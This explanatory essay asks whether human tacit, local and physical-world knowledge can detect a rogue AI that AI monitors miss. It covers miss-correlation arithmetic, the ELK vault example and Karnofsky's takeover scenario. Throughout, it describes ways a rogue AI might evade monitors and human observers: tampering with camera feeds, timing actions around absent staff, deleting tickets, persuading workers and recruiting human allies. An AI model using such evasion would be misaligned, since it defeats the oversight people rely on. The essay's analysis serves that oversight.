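# Tacit, local and physical-world knowledge as a human means of detecting rogue AI

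## What people know that is not written down, and what makes a detector independent

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle or pick out a friend's face in a crowd. Local knowledge is knowledge of particular people, places and circumstances, held by those on the spot. Economists, philosophers and sociologists have written about both since the 1940s, mostly in arguments over central planning, science and the teaching of skills. Both are now relevant to AI safety because they may help people detect rogue AI.

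A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its operators did not approve, whether or not it intends harm. To catch one, developers use other AI systems, called AI monitors, to check its outputs and the records of its actions for signs of misconduct, because people cannot read that much material fast enough. But a monitor may overlook the same things as the system it watches if developers trained both on similar text with similar methods, and if both receive only information that passes through a computer.

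If the monitors miss a rogue AI, people may still notice signs of it. An electrician may find a row of supposedly idle machines running hot. A clerk may get a perfectly worded request and think that her manager would never have asked for that. A detection channel is a route by which someone picks up a sign of a threat, recognises it and passes it to a person who can act. Whether these observations form such a channel depends on what kind of knowledge people are using and on whether they fail in the same cases as the monitors.

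### Four accounts of unwritten knowledge

The phrase most people quote, "we can know more than we can tell", is the starting point of *The Tacit Dimension* (2009 edition) by Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) explains that when we recognise a thing, we attend to the whole and rely on the parts without attending to them, so we usually cannot report them. Attending to the parts does not help much, because it spoils the performance. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers, for example, can paralyse himself. Medical students struggle for weeks before they see true shapes in a lung X-ray, and once they can, they are no better able than their teachers were to say what they have learned.

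Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when asked. A technician who insists that a pump sounds wrong but cannot explain why is in roughly the same position.

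The economist Friedrich Hayek described a different kind of knowledge, much of which is easy to put into words. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the grounds that it has trouble using knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, such as knowing that a machine is half idle, that a colleague has an unused skill, or that a cargo ship is about to sail with room in the hold. He thought practically everyone has some advantage over everyone else in this kind of knowledge. It cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the decision may depend on those differences. The planner must therefore find some way to leave the decision to the "man on the spot".

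Part of that argument is out of date, because the statistician of 1945 worked with totals, whereas an AI system can read every invoice and message individually. Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, a series of essays on classic economics papers, replies that Hayek's problem was never only one of computing power. A shopkeeper notices a shift in demand or an engineer improvises a substitute part, and nobody records it, or they record it too late. Kiesling, in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, goes further and separates knowledge that is scattered among people from knowledge that does not exist until someone has to choose. A person asked out of the blue what she would pay for a can of sparkling water probably cannot say, but she can after a five-mile walk on a hot day. Suspicion is probably similar. An accounts clerk could not list in advance all the requests that would strike her as odd, so no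 such list exists for anyone to copy.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the Yale political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word metis for both practical skill and knowledge of local facts. He meant the practised adaptability that people need in situations that are broadly alike but never quite identical, such as sailing, fishing or shearing sheep. He also wrote that formal order "is always and to some degree parasitic on informal processes" that the formal scheme does not recognise and could not create by itself. In an organization, formal order includes the organization chart and the rulebook, while the informal part is organizational context, such as who really decides, what counts as normal and which rules everyone ignores.

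Scott had a homely illustration of how officials and locals come to know different things. In his essay for the online magazine *Cato Unbound* (2010) he describes a road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Each name tells the people who use it where the road goes. To the state it is Route 77, since several other towns also have a Durham Road and an ambulance driver needs to know which one. (By writing this down Scott put the local names on the record, and any model trained on his essay now has them.)

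Scott thought local knowledge had limits. In *Seeing Like a State*, he grants that African farmers who understood their fields remarkably well still lacked what a microscope or an aerial photograph could have shown them. In the same chapter, he reports that some properties of living soil can be measured precisely, while a practised observer can recognise others that are hard to measure. People hope for something similar in human oversight of AI, with instruments and people on the spot each detecting some of what the other misses. But the analogy is imperfect because a rogue AI, unlike soil, may try to deceive the people inspecting it.

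### Why knowledge stays tacit

Earlier writers had not sorted tacit knowledge into types. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent years studying how laboratories learn from one another to build a working laser, did so in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He classified it by what stops people from making it explicit and found three obstacles.

People leave relational tacit knowledge unspoken for ordinary reasons. Someone may be keeping a secret, as when one of the laser scientists Collins studied told visitors the truth and nothing but the truth, "but not the whole truth". The expert may not realise what the novice needs to hear. Or spelling everything out may not be worth the effort. Collins's example of this last case is an old warehouseman who could not list where everything is but can walk straight to any part you describe. A firm could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue,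 but it may not bother if he is reliable.

Somatic tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how human bodies and brains work. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing a bicycle, which relates the radius of the curve the rider must steer to his speed and angle of tilt, but he remarked that it doesn't help anybody learn to ride. Collins sees this as a human limitation. A rider cannot apply the formula in time, but an engineer can still build it into a machine.

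Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in it. One example is the rule against walking too close to others in the street. Following it requires knowing what "too close" means, which changes with the crowd, the hour and the place, and any further rule written to define it will also need interpreting. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to his reviewers, Collins adds that machines can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

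On Collins's account, people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but they cannot do this with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He is more careful on this point than many who cite him, and allows that some genius might explain the social tomorrow. Not everyone accepts the category of collective tacit knowledge. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that an account of people's capacities for understanding and interpretation can explain the same things without a collective entity that holds the knowledge.

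### Why a model lacks it

For AI oversight, it helps to adjust Collins's categories slightly and ask why a given model lacks a piece of knowledge. There are three possible reasons: nobody recorded it, somebody keeps the record private, or nobody can articulate it. A microphone or a diligent note-taker can create a missing record, and a password can give the model access to a private one. Only the third reason is a limit in principle, and by Collins's own account that limit is provisional.

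Machines can learn some tacit knowledge from examples, as people do. Polanyi's medical students learned to read X-rays by seeing a great many of them, without anyone telling them the rules. A model trained on a great many X-rays does something similar. Knowledge that people cannot put into words is out of a machine's reach only when examples cannot convey it either.

Four sources of human knowledge are at issue in the debate over rogue AI, and they fare differently under this test.

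Organizational context mostly goes unrecorded because everyone who needs it already knows it. They know, for example, that the finance director approves everything on a Friday or that the second signature on a form is a formality. Some of this does appear in private messages, which a model with access to the company's mail could read. The rest is a sense of how far one can bend a rule in a particular office before colleagues begin to mind. This is collective knowledge in Collins's sense, and the strongest candidate for something a model could not get from documents.

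Physical observation covers what people see, hear, smell and touch around machines and buildings. A machine usually lacks this information because there is no sensor where the person is standing. Recognising what a noise means may well be tacit knowledge, but of the somatic kind, so a machine could in principle learn it from enough recordings.

All three reasons apply to personal relationships. Friends write each other private messages and say much more that no one records. They also recognise one another in ways they cannot explain. Polanyi (1962) mentions in *Tacit Knowing* that British police kept slides of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and that the likeness could still serve only as one clue among others. People make the same type of judgement about character when they decide whether a colleague would say a particular thing.

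An off-network signal is a sign of trouble that reaches a person without passing through a computer network, such as an unfamiliar van at the loading dock or a neighbour who asks why the generators ran all night. Such signs are easy to put into words. The model lacks the information because it never passed through a network, and a networked camera at the gate would be enough to reveal the van.

So most of what people know and models do not is unavailable to models for ordinary reasons that could be removed. This knowledge can still be useful, because a rogue AI has to deal with the sensors and records that exist now. But codification, which turns unwritten knowledge into data that a machine can store and use, can gradually remove the advantage.

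### When a second detector helps

Knowing something the machines do not know is worth little for detection unless it changes which threats get through. The standard way to express this is with the correlation between misses. Let q1 be the share of threats that one detector misses and q2 the share that another misses. Score every miss as 1 and every catch as 0, and let r be the correlation between the two sets of scores over the same threats. Rearranging the definition of correlation gives the rate of joint misses, the threats that both detectors fail to catch:

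P(both miss) = q1q2 + r√(q1(1−q1)q2(1−q2))

The product q1q2 is the rate at which both detectors would miss by chance alone. The rest of the joint miss rate comes from the correlation between their misses. A detector is independent if its misses are uncorrelated with those of the other detectors, which here means r = 0.

If two AI monitors each miss 10% of threats and their misses are independent, both will miss 1%. If their misses instead have a correlation r of 0.8 (a figure assumed for illustration), this adds 0.8 × 0.09, or 7.2 percentage points, for a joint miss rate of 8.2%. The second monitor catches 90% of all threats but only 18% of those the first missed. Adding a person who misses 70% of threats, but whose misses are independent of the monitors', reduces the joint miss rate to 70% of 8.2%, or 5.7%.

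| Detectors | Threats that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One AI monitor (misses 10%) | 10.0% |
| Two such monitors, r = 0.8 | 8.2% |
| One monitor and an independent person (misses 70%) | 7.0% |
| Two monitors, r = 0.8, and the same person | 5.7% |
| Two monitors, if they were independent | 1.0% |

A poor detector can therefore help if it is independent. With these numbers, a monitor does better paired with the inattentive human than with a second excellent monitor, and this holds whenever the correlation between the monitors is above two-thirds. The bottom row shows that developers would gain far more from monitors that failed independently of each other, if they could build them, than from adding this person.

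Even a weak correlation between the technician's misses and the monitors' joint misses would erase her contribution. The 5.7% figure assumes a correlation of zero. At 0.1 it rises to 7.0%, and just below 0.2 it is back at 8.2% and she adds nothing. A weak correlation is enough because she already misses 70% of threats, so she doesn't have to do much worse on the hard ones to miss them all. Being human doesn't guarantee a correlation of zero. If an intrusion leaves almost no trace in the logs and none in the building, the monitors and the technician will both miss it even though they have no flaw in common. A negative correlation of the same size would lower the figure by about as much, so people whose attention happened to fall where the monitors are weakest would do better than independent ones.

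The formula for the joint miss rate counts misses but leaves out false alarms, so it overstates the value of someone who objects at random. A ten-sided die that raised the alarm on three of its faces would miss 70% of threats, independently, and would also bring the joint miss rate down to 5.7%. But it would raise the alarm on 30% of harmless activity too. The die lacks private information, meaning information relevant to the decision that the person has and the algorithm does not. A human detector is useful only if she objects to threats more often than to harmless activity, and how far real people manage that needs to be measured.

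### Access, recognition, transmission

The 70% is easier to understand when detection is split into three steps. A sign of trouble must come within a person's reach (access), she must realise that it means trouble (recognition), and her warning must get to someone with the power to act (transmission). Her chance of detecting a threat is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose a sign reaches her in half of all cases, she recognises three-quarters of the signs she meets, and four-fifths of her warnings get through. Although none of these figures is bad on its own, together they mean she detects only 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 30%, of threats and misses the other 70%.

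Polanyi tells how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a man named Gold, his suspected accomplice, but recognized him when questioners showed him a film of Gold walking about. Polanyi used the episode to show how delicate recognition is. It also shows that access and recognition can be separate steps. The camera let Fuchs see Gold without being in the room with him, but Fuchs still had to recognize him, so adding cameras does not automatically remove the need for a human.

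Of the writers above, Hayek is the most useful on access, since his "man on the spot" is valuable because of where he is. Polanyi writes about recognition. Transmission is the difficult step, and tacit knowledge makes it harder, because a person who cannot say why something is wrong has to persuade a superior who cannot see it. Scott noted that an outsider who depends on a local guide, with no compass of his own, is open to manipulation by the guide. The superior is in a similar position, so a sensible one will discount warnings that come without reasons, including some that are correct.

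Hayek thought that prices get round this difficulty in markets. When tin grows scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without needing to know why. There is no equivalent of a price for passing on a suspicion about an AI. Hayek's other remedy, letting the person on the spot decide, applies better here. A technician with the authority to cut the power can act without convincing anyone else. But if she has to report what she saw through an email system that the rogue AI can read or alter, her evidence loses the advantage of never having touched the network.

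### Independent is not the same as unpredictable

People who favour human detection often conflate two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that human errors are independent of AI errors, and the second is that an AI cannot anticipate what humans will detect.

Independence estimated from past threats gives no protection against an opponent who plans the next one around the detector. A guard who walks round a building at the same hour every night may have missed past break-ins independently of the alarm system, but a burglar who learns his timetable will come at another hour. Scott's essay describes a historical case of the same weakness. When France taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street, peasants built houses with as few openings as possible. If a rogue AI learns when the technician is away and acts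 only then, her miss rate in the arithmetic above rises from 70% to 100%, and the joint miss rate returns to 8.2%.

Arriving unannounced makes little difference if an auditor reads the same logs as the AI monitor, because both will miss whatever the logs leave out.

The two claims also need different evidence. Testing independence means comparing what people and monitors missed in the same set of cases, while testing unpredictability means asking an AI to forecast what people will notice and checking how often it is right. Independence is enough to catch a system that goes wrong through a badly specified goal and makes no effort to hide, because such a system does not adapt to its observers, but unpredictability also matters once the AI is trying to avoid detection.

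Even then, the AI does not need to know what the clerk knows. It may be enough for it to know that clerks notice things and to avoid any step that a clerk would handle. That would stop the clerk from detecting it, but it would also rule out every plan that needs her signature.

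## The case that people hold a channel AI cannot reach

The boldest claim for human detection is that people pick up signs of trouble that a rogue AI has no way of learning about, so it cannot hide from them however capable it becomes. Hardly anyone has argued for this directly, on the AI safety forums or elsewhere. Anyone who wants the argument has to put it together from essays on central planning, an account of how organizations adopt AI, and a puzzle about a camera. It goes like this:

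1. Some of the knowledge people use to tell normal from abnormal is scattered among them, and nobody has recorded it.
2. Much of this knowledge does not exist until people act.
3. A rogue AI cannot do serious harm without at some point touching money, machines, buildings or people.
4. People near that point can see that something is off.
5. The AI cannot plan around signs it does not know exist.

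If all five claims are true, people have a detection channel that a rogue AI can neither reach nor avoid. Economists since Hayek have defended the claims about scattered and newly created knowledge. Two computer scientists come close to saying that a rogue AI must interact with the outside world. The other two claims, that bystanders would notice something odd and that the AI could not plan around what they see, are inferences from remarks about other subjects.

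### What a planner cannot collect

In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to run the Soviet economy, and the Polish economist Oskar Lange thought a computer could solve the necessary equations in less than half a second. Advanced AI has revived these hopes. *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, replies that processing power was never the obstacle. No database contains a farmer's knowledge that one field drains badly in its southeast corner, or the change a sales rep notices in an old client's body language.

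The essay's main example is a bank manager meeting a local business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since earlier meetings, though she could not list these cues. She also knows the town, and the Cosmos Institute thinks she pays closer attention because she will suffer if the loan goes bad.

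Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about organizations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Much organizational knowledge is tacit and has not been written down, "much less in a form that can be learned passively". They conclude that AI developers may have to learn each sector, and sometimes each organization, separately. The AI company Thinking Machines also calls productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", in a statement reported in the *Wall Street Journal* and quoted by the blogger DBx (2026). The company concludes that anyone trying to gather this knowledge for a centralized intelligence faces the central planner's problem.

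The Cosmos Institute argues that filming many bank managers and training a model to reach the same verdicts would not be enough to replace them. It concedes that a similar approach worked for driving, which Polanyi had used as an example of a skill that theory could not replace. But it says driving is mostly seeing and moving in a constrained environment, whereas a bank manager has to interpret another person. It adds that a training set contains only what somebody chose to record, such as the transcript and the outcome of the loan, and leaves out the handshake.

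The concession about driving weakens the case for human detection more than it weakens the case against planning. Hearing that a fan is running badly is more like driving than like judging a borrower, and filming the handshake would add it to the data.

The Hayekian argument also does not cover the difference between planning an economy and evading detection. A planner needs an enormous amount of local knowledge, and falling a little short everywhere is enough to make the plan fail. A rogue AI needs to know only what the few people near its own plan are likely to notice, so it could evade detection even if it were very bad at planning an economy.

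### Knowledge that appears when someone acts

The Cosmos Institute uses the Walkman to make the same point that Kiesling makes with a can of sparkling water. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, even though its own market research repeatedly showed no demand for a tape player that could not record.

An investigation can also create new knowledge. If the bank manager asks on a whim to see the stockroom, the owner's reaction is new information, and he could not have prepared for her request by reading her files. The Cosmos Institute stresses that she takes part in the conversation and that her questions change what there is to observe. The claim about newly created knowledge is therefore most convincing for people who ask questions and open cupboards, and much less so for someone who is merely in the building.

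The essay also retells a story from the economist Israel Kirzner about a mother with a teething child. She pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a colourful toy, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She already knew everything she needed to make one, but it had not occurred to her to do so. The Cosmos Institute uses the story to argue that planners could collect all the facts in an economy and still miss an opportunity. The argument applies equally to human witnesses, since an employee may see every piece of a rogue AI's plan and never put them together.

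### Where a rogue AI has to touch the world

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the concern with AI should be power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and that intelligence alone does not confer it. They expect organizations to let a system make consequential decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. They also count on financial controls, safety regulations and the security rule that a program should have only the access it needs. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

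For some kinds of harm, it is reasonable to infer that a rogue AI would have to act where someone could notice, though this isn't true of every case. Renting a warehouse, moving a large sum of money or getting a technician to swap a part all involve at least one person. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, had to reach a hall full of machinery.

The inference is weak for other kinds of harm. An AI that copies itself to another company's servers, plants a flaw in widely used software or spoils the results of safety research may affect only data for months. Premise 3 could still be true in such cases, because the consequences eventually reach people, but by then it may be too late to prevent the harm. A defender of the human channel therefore needs to show that the consequences reach people early enough for them to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't argue this.

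They do help with a different objection, that human review of AI doesn't work. They agree that a person who must approve every decision tends to become a rubber stamp, or else the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. An electrician checking a breaker isn't approving anything the AI does, so she has nothing to rubber-stamp, and her employer would pay her anyway because the breaker needs checking.

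Contact with people also lets the AI talk to them. For example, it can send the electrician a plausible work order that explains the extra cabling. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI is easier to control if concerns about superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. That condition is more doubtful now than it was in 2025.

### Looking into the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes what can go wrong when people judge an AI's work through sensors. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the cameras will show after each possible series of actions, and its operators prefer the actions that lead to good-looking footage. Protecting the diamond produces such footage, but so does letting a thief take it and altering the camera feed. The operators see the same picture in both cases and give both the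 same score, even though the AI's predictions may take account of the tampering.

Asking the AI may not help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical language model that answers every question with what the human is most likely to believe, so it says yes when asked whether it is being completely honest.

A person who opens the vault door does not depend on the camera feed. The AI can put a diamond on the screen by changing some data, but to put one in the room it needs an object and somebody or something to carry it there. Looking in person can still mislead. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the report, mentions that someone might leave a fake diamond in the vault, and a visitor who glances at the fake and accepts it as real has done no better than the camera.

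So the visit makes deception harder but not impossible. That still helps, because a rogue AI that has to arrange for a fake diamond needs another supplier, another delivery and another person who might wonder what is going on. The visitor can also choose what to examine after she arrives, whether by picking up the diamond, holding it to the light or asking the guard why he has moved his chair. A fixed camera has only one view, and the AI can learn exactly what it includes.

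Machines can share some of these advantages. After the report came out, people suggested hiding a second sensor on a closed circuit, so the AI would not know to tamper with it. Another suggestion was to put a tag inside the diamond that answers coded challenges, so nobody could fake the picture without first stealing the tag's secret. People's advantage is mostly that they are already in the building and that no plan of the building shows what each of them notices.

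Christiano and colleagues wanted to train the AI to report what it knows about events off screen, rather than send someone into the vault. This would also help where a visit is useless. A visitor can check for a diamond, but visiting won't tell her whether one of a million lines of software is malicious.

### Signs the AI does not know about

In the technical discussion, the hidden sensor comes closest to the claim that an AI cannot plan around signs it does not know exist. Among the essayists, the Cosmos Institute comes closest. It argues that a system without direct perception of the world can find regularities within the framework people give it but will not recognise when that framework stops fitting. This argument is about planners misreading an economy. Applying it to a rogue AI misreading a workplace requires a further inference, which is weak if the AI has been reading the workplace's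 email for a year.

Hiding a sensor also becomes less effective with use. If developers keep checking it while they build the AI and correcting the AI according to what they find, they end up training the AI against that sensor as well. The same could happen with a human observer. Suppose a technician catches an AI agent misusing a machine because she smells hot cable, and the developers retrain the agent until such incidents stop. They may have taught it not to misuse the machine, or they may have taught it to avoid heating the cable when it does.

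Defenders can fairly reply that learning about the cable teaches an AI nothing about the next sign. But an AI can take precautions without knowing what the signs are, as a burglar wears gloves without knowing which surfaces the police will dust. Premise 5 is therefore true of particular signs, but much less true of the general fact that people notice things.

### Knowing what normal looks like

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that someone nearby will notice when something is wrong. The bank manager has met this client before, and some of her cues are changes in him. Without those earlier meetings, she would be a stranger watching a nervous man ask for money, and many honest people are nervous when they do that.

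Many people near a rogue AI would be in the stranger's position. A night guard in a data centre sees lights blinking on the racks but doesn't know what pattern is normal. Where AI agents are new, nobody has had time to learn how they ordinarily behave. Worse, if an agent has been misbehaving since it arrived, the staff have learned to regard its misbehaviour as normal.

Even someone who knows the place well has to decide which oddities matter. A conscientious technician might notice something strange once a month, or 360 times over a thirty-year career. If one of those oddities is the work of a rogue AI, the other 359 have ordinary causes, such as contractors, faulty thermostats and colleagues who forgot to fill in a form. She will probably have stopped reporting oddities by the time the rogue AI causes one.

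Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, because the harm lies in how an attacker combines several innocent-looking tasks. A person who sees only one step of a rogue AI's plan has the same problem. A clerk sees an ordinary invoice, and a porter sees an ordinary delivery. Being physically present does not give the clerk the missing context, though she sometimes has it for other reasons. If she knows that her firm closed the office named on the invoice, for example, she can catch what the model could not.

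### Many weak observers

Defenders reply that no single person has to be good at spotting a rogue AI, because the AI has to get past everybody. The chance that everybody misses it shrinks quickly as the number of observers grows, provided their misses are independent. For example, a plan that involves a payment, a delivery and some rewiring gives accounts staff, loading dock workers and electricians each a chance to notice it.

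The reply is reasonable but incomplete, and it explains why a firm would want observers in different jobs. Ten electricians with the same training and supervisor share an idea of what is normal, and one message from the supervisor about "planned upgrade work" can reassure all ten. The clerk and the porter are less likely to miss the same things the electricians miss. But more observers also raise more false alarms, so a firm that listens to everyone will mostly hear about ordinary faults, such as broken thermostats.

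Looking for reports that agree is the obvious way to deal with the false alarms, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument's first premise, that what people know is too scattered and too hard to express for anyone to gather in one place. If that is true, it is unclear who could connect the clerk's doubt with the porter's. Defenders can answer that people only need to pass on the alarm, not their reasons for it. But someone still has to notice that three alarms came from the same floor in one week. If the firm leaves that job to a program that reads the maintenance tickets, a rogue AI with access to the tickets can hide the pattern by deleting two of them.

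## The case that the channel is closing or too weak to matter

A firm that wants to connect a clerk's doubts with a porter's could try to record more of what both know on its computers, where software can compare it. Many firms already have commercial reasons to do this, and some economists expect AI to make it much easier. If they are right, machines will gradually acquire the knowledge that gave people an advantage over a rogue AI. A capable AI could also evade detection without having that knowledge.

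### Why headquarters leaves decisions to others

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether Hayek's case for the "man on the spot" still holds if AI can do all the cognitive work people do. To answer, they model who should own what, building on the theory of the firm developed by the economists Grossman, Hart and Moore.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. Each café can belong to either the headquarters or its manager. Everyone can put effort into things that no contract could specify, such as getting to know what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds. A manager who owns her café gets a larger share because she could have carried on alone, so she has more reason to make the effort.

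The advantage of central ownership is that a headquarters can make the cafés work together. Directing both at once multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ ≥ 1. If she owned her café, she could earn a fraction α of that return without the headquarters, where α is between 0 and 1.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join. A manager joins before the headquarters in half of the orders, and then adds only what she can earn alone. In one-sixth she joins a headquarters that has no other manager yet. In the remaining third she arrives last, and her contribution is the same whoever owns the cafés. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

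λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

The headquarters' incentive is at least as strong when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If a manager could earn a fifth of her return alone (α = 0.2), coordination has to raise the return by more than 60%.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection by giving each manager a second asset, her local knowledge. They assume that a café is worthless without this knowledge and that it is inalienable, meaning she cannot hand it over. If a headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager on its side, it can earn nothing from the other café, so owning that café gives it no bargaining power. A manager who doesn't own her café can't carry on alone. Ownership by the headquarters therefore weakens her incentive without strengthening its own, so the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek would have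 advised.

### What changes when the knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI undermines the assumption that managers cannot hand their knowledge over. It makes existing records usable, for example by reading scanned paper. It learns skills from traces that experts leave as they work, such as transcripts and eye-tracking data. It also finds patterns that no person ever knew, as fraud-detection systems do. Once the headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again, and Hayek's conclusion holds only where coordination is worth little.

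The headquarters also needs to be able to digest what it collects. Suppose there are N similar cafés and it can process information from only K of them. Central ownership is then sure to win if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can follow ten of them needs λ to be above 12, while one that can follow all 100 needs λ to be only slightly above 1.2. Greater processing capacity could therefore shift decisions to the centre even if AI learned nothing more about cafés.

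From this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. The prediction does not follow from codification alone. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in slides also titled *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use a simpler model with one entrepreneur and one headquarters. In that model, making knowledge transferable makes central ownership possible, but whether central ownership is better depends on whether the entrepreneur's or the headquarters' effort matters more.

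### Cookies and supermarkets

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s, headquarters at the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff came to decide what each store stocked. The market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger.

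Most of this happened before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends need not predict what more powerful AI will do. The evidence is also about who makes decisions, which is not quite the same as who has knowledge. The Mrs. Fields system used forecasts of customer traffic, so it could override a manager's decisions without containing what she knew. A manager who no longer decides when to bake can also still notice physical problems in the store, such as the smell of a burning oven.

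They accept that people are still better at reading faces and voices and at handling rare situations, on which machines have little data. They expect this advantage to shrink to rarer and more idiosyncratic cases. This should slightly help the case for human detection, since an attack by a rogue AI would be very rare and idiosyncratic, though people will not have had any practice with one either.

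### Whether the knowledge ends up in one place

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb replies that headquarters often holds the tacit knowledge. A franchise's central office has the unwritten skill in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already codifies much of what the local outlet does. AI could therefore spread knowledge from the central office to local outlets. A restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb adds that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why access to transformative AI should stay limited, and that earlier computing technologies spread widely.

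The reply matters for oversight because it implies that a person with authority stays on site, where she can act on a suspicion without persuading a distant superior. It gives less reason to think that her knowledge will stay out of AI's reach. An owner who runs her restaurant with an AI assistant has to tell it about her suppliers, staff and regulars, so the AI gets that knowledge whether decisions are made locally or centrally.

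In a 2023 Project Syndicate column, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu called AI central planning only a superficial answer to Hayek. Hayek was concerned with how people create new information as circumstances change, and Acemoglu doubts that even a very powerful language model could handle that. He also points out that a planner with good information may use it badly. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and he used it to extract as much grain as possible while five million people starved.

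Acemoglu thought the deeper challenge was that a few companies would centralise information until a large share of humanity got it from the same model, and he wanted regulation to prevent this. His worry was economic and political, but it also applies to detection. If a clerk, an electrician and their supervisor all ask the same assistant whether something looks normal, they will tend to miss the same things. They may also miss what the AI monitors miss if those monitors run on a similar model.

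### What follows for oversight

None of these economists was writing about rogue AI, so what follows is an inference. If headquarters' AI goes rogue, or if another rogue AI can read the same database, it can look up which invoices the clerk queries and which noises the technician reports, and avoid producing either. This would happen first in firms that record the most about their staff's work, which are probably also the firms that give AI agents the most to do.

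The model may overstate the loss, however, because it gives each asset exactly one owner. That assumption fits an oven better than knowledge, which people can share without losing. A shopkeeper still remembers who likes peppermint ice cream after the till records reach headquarters. People whose knowledge has been copied can still notice things, so they mainly lose the element of surprise. AI monitors can also use the copy, and may catch some of what only the shopkeeper caught before.

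It would be worse if people stopped learning, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation may weaken the incentive to invest in human skill. That would leave less new knowledge for anyone to record. But by their own inequality, the manager has more reason to make an effort under central ownership whenever λ, the value of coordination, is above 1 + 3α. The warning fits cases where λ is lower and central ownership is preferable only because the headquarters' own effort is so valuable.

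### An AI that does not need to know

A rogue AI could also avoid detection without learning what people know, by operating where nobody is around to notice it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity through sheer numbers. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

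Karnofsky concedes that if everyone could see what these AIs were trying to do, people could shut down the places where most of the servers are, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to operate before anyone realised. The methods he suggests they might use to get it would, between them, interfere with all three steps of detection: access, recognition and transmission.

In some rogue AI scenarios, people on site could not detect the signs. Copies of an AI might find security holes in their own company's servers and use the machines as a base while appearing to work hard for the company. Because these machines are supposed to be busy, an electrician who might notice idle machines running hot would see nothing unusual.

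Other signs would be visible but look ordinary. The AIs could recruit human allies who rent servers and buy property in their own names. To a landlord, these allies would look like a small trading firm that needs a lot of computers. Even if he knows the building and the town extremely well, and everything he believes about the tenants is true, he may not realize that they are helping AIs.

A witness who becomes suspicious still has to get a warning through, and the AI may be quicker. Machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people, as Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If an employee reports a worry on Friday evening and her manager reads it on Monday morning, a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person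 would have had the equivalent of almost seven years to think. That would not speed up physical work such as driving a lorry, but the system could have an explanation ready before the manager reads the report.

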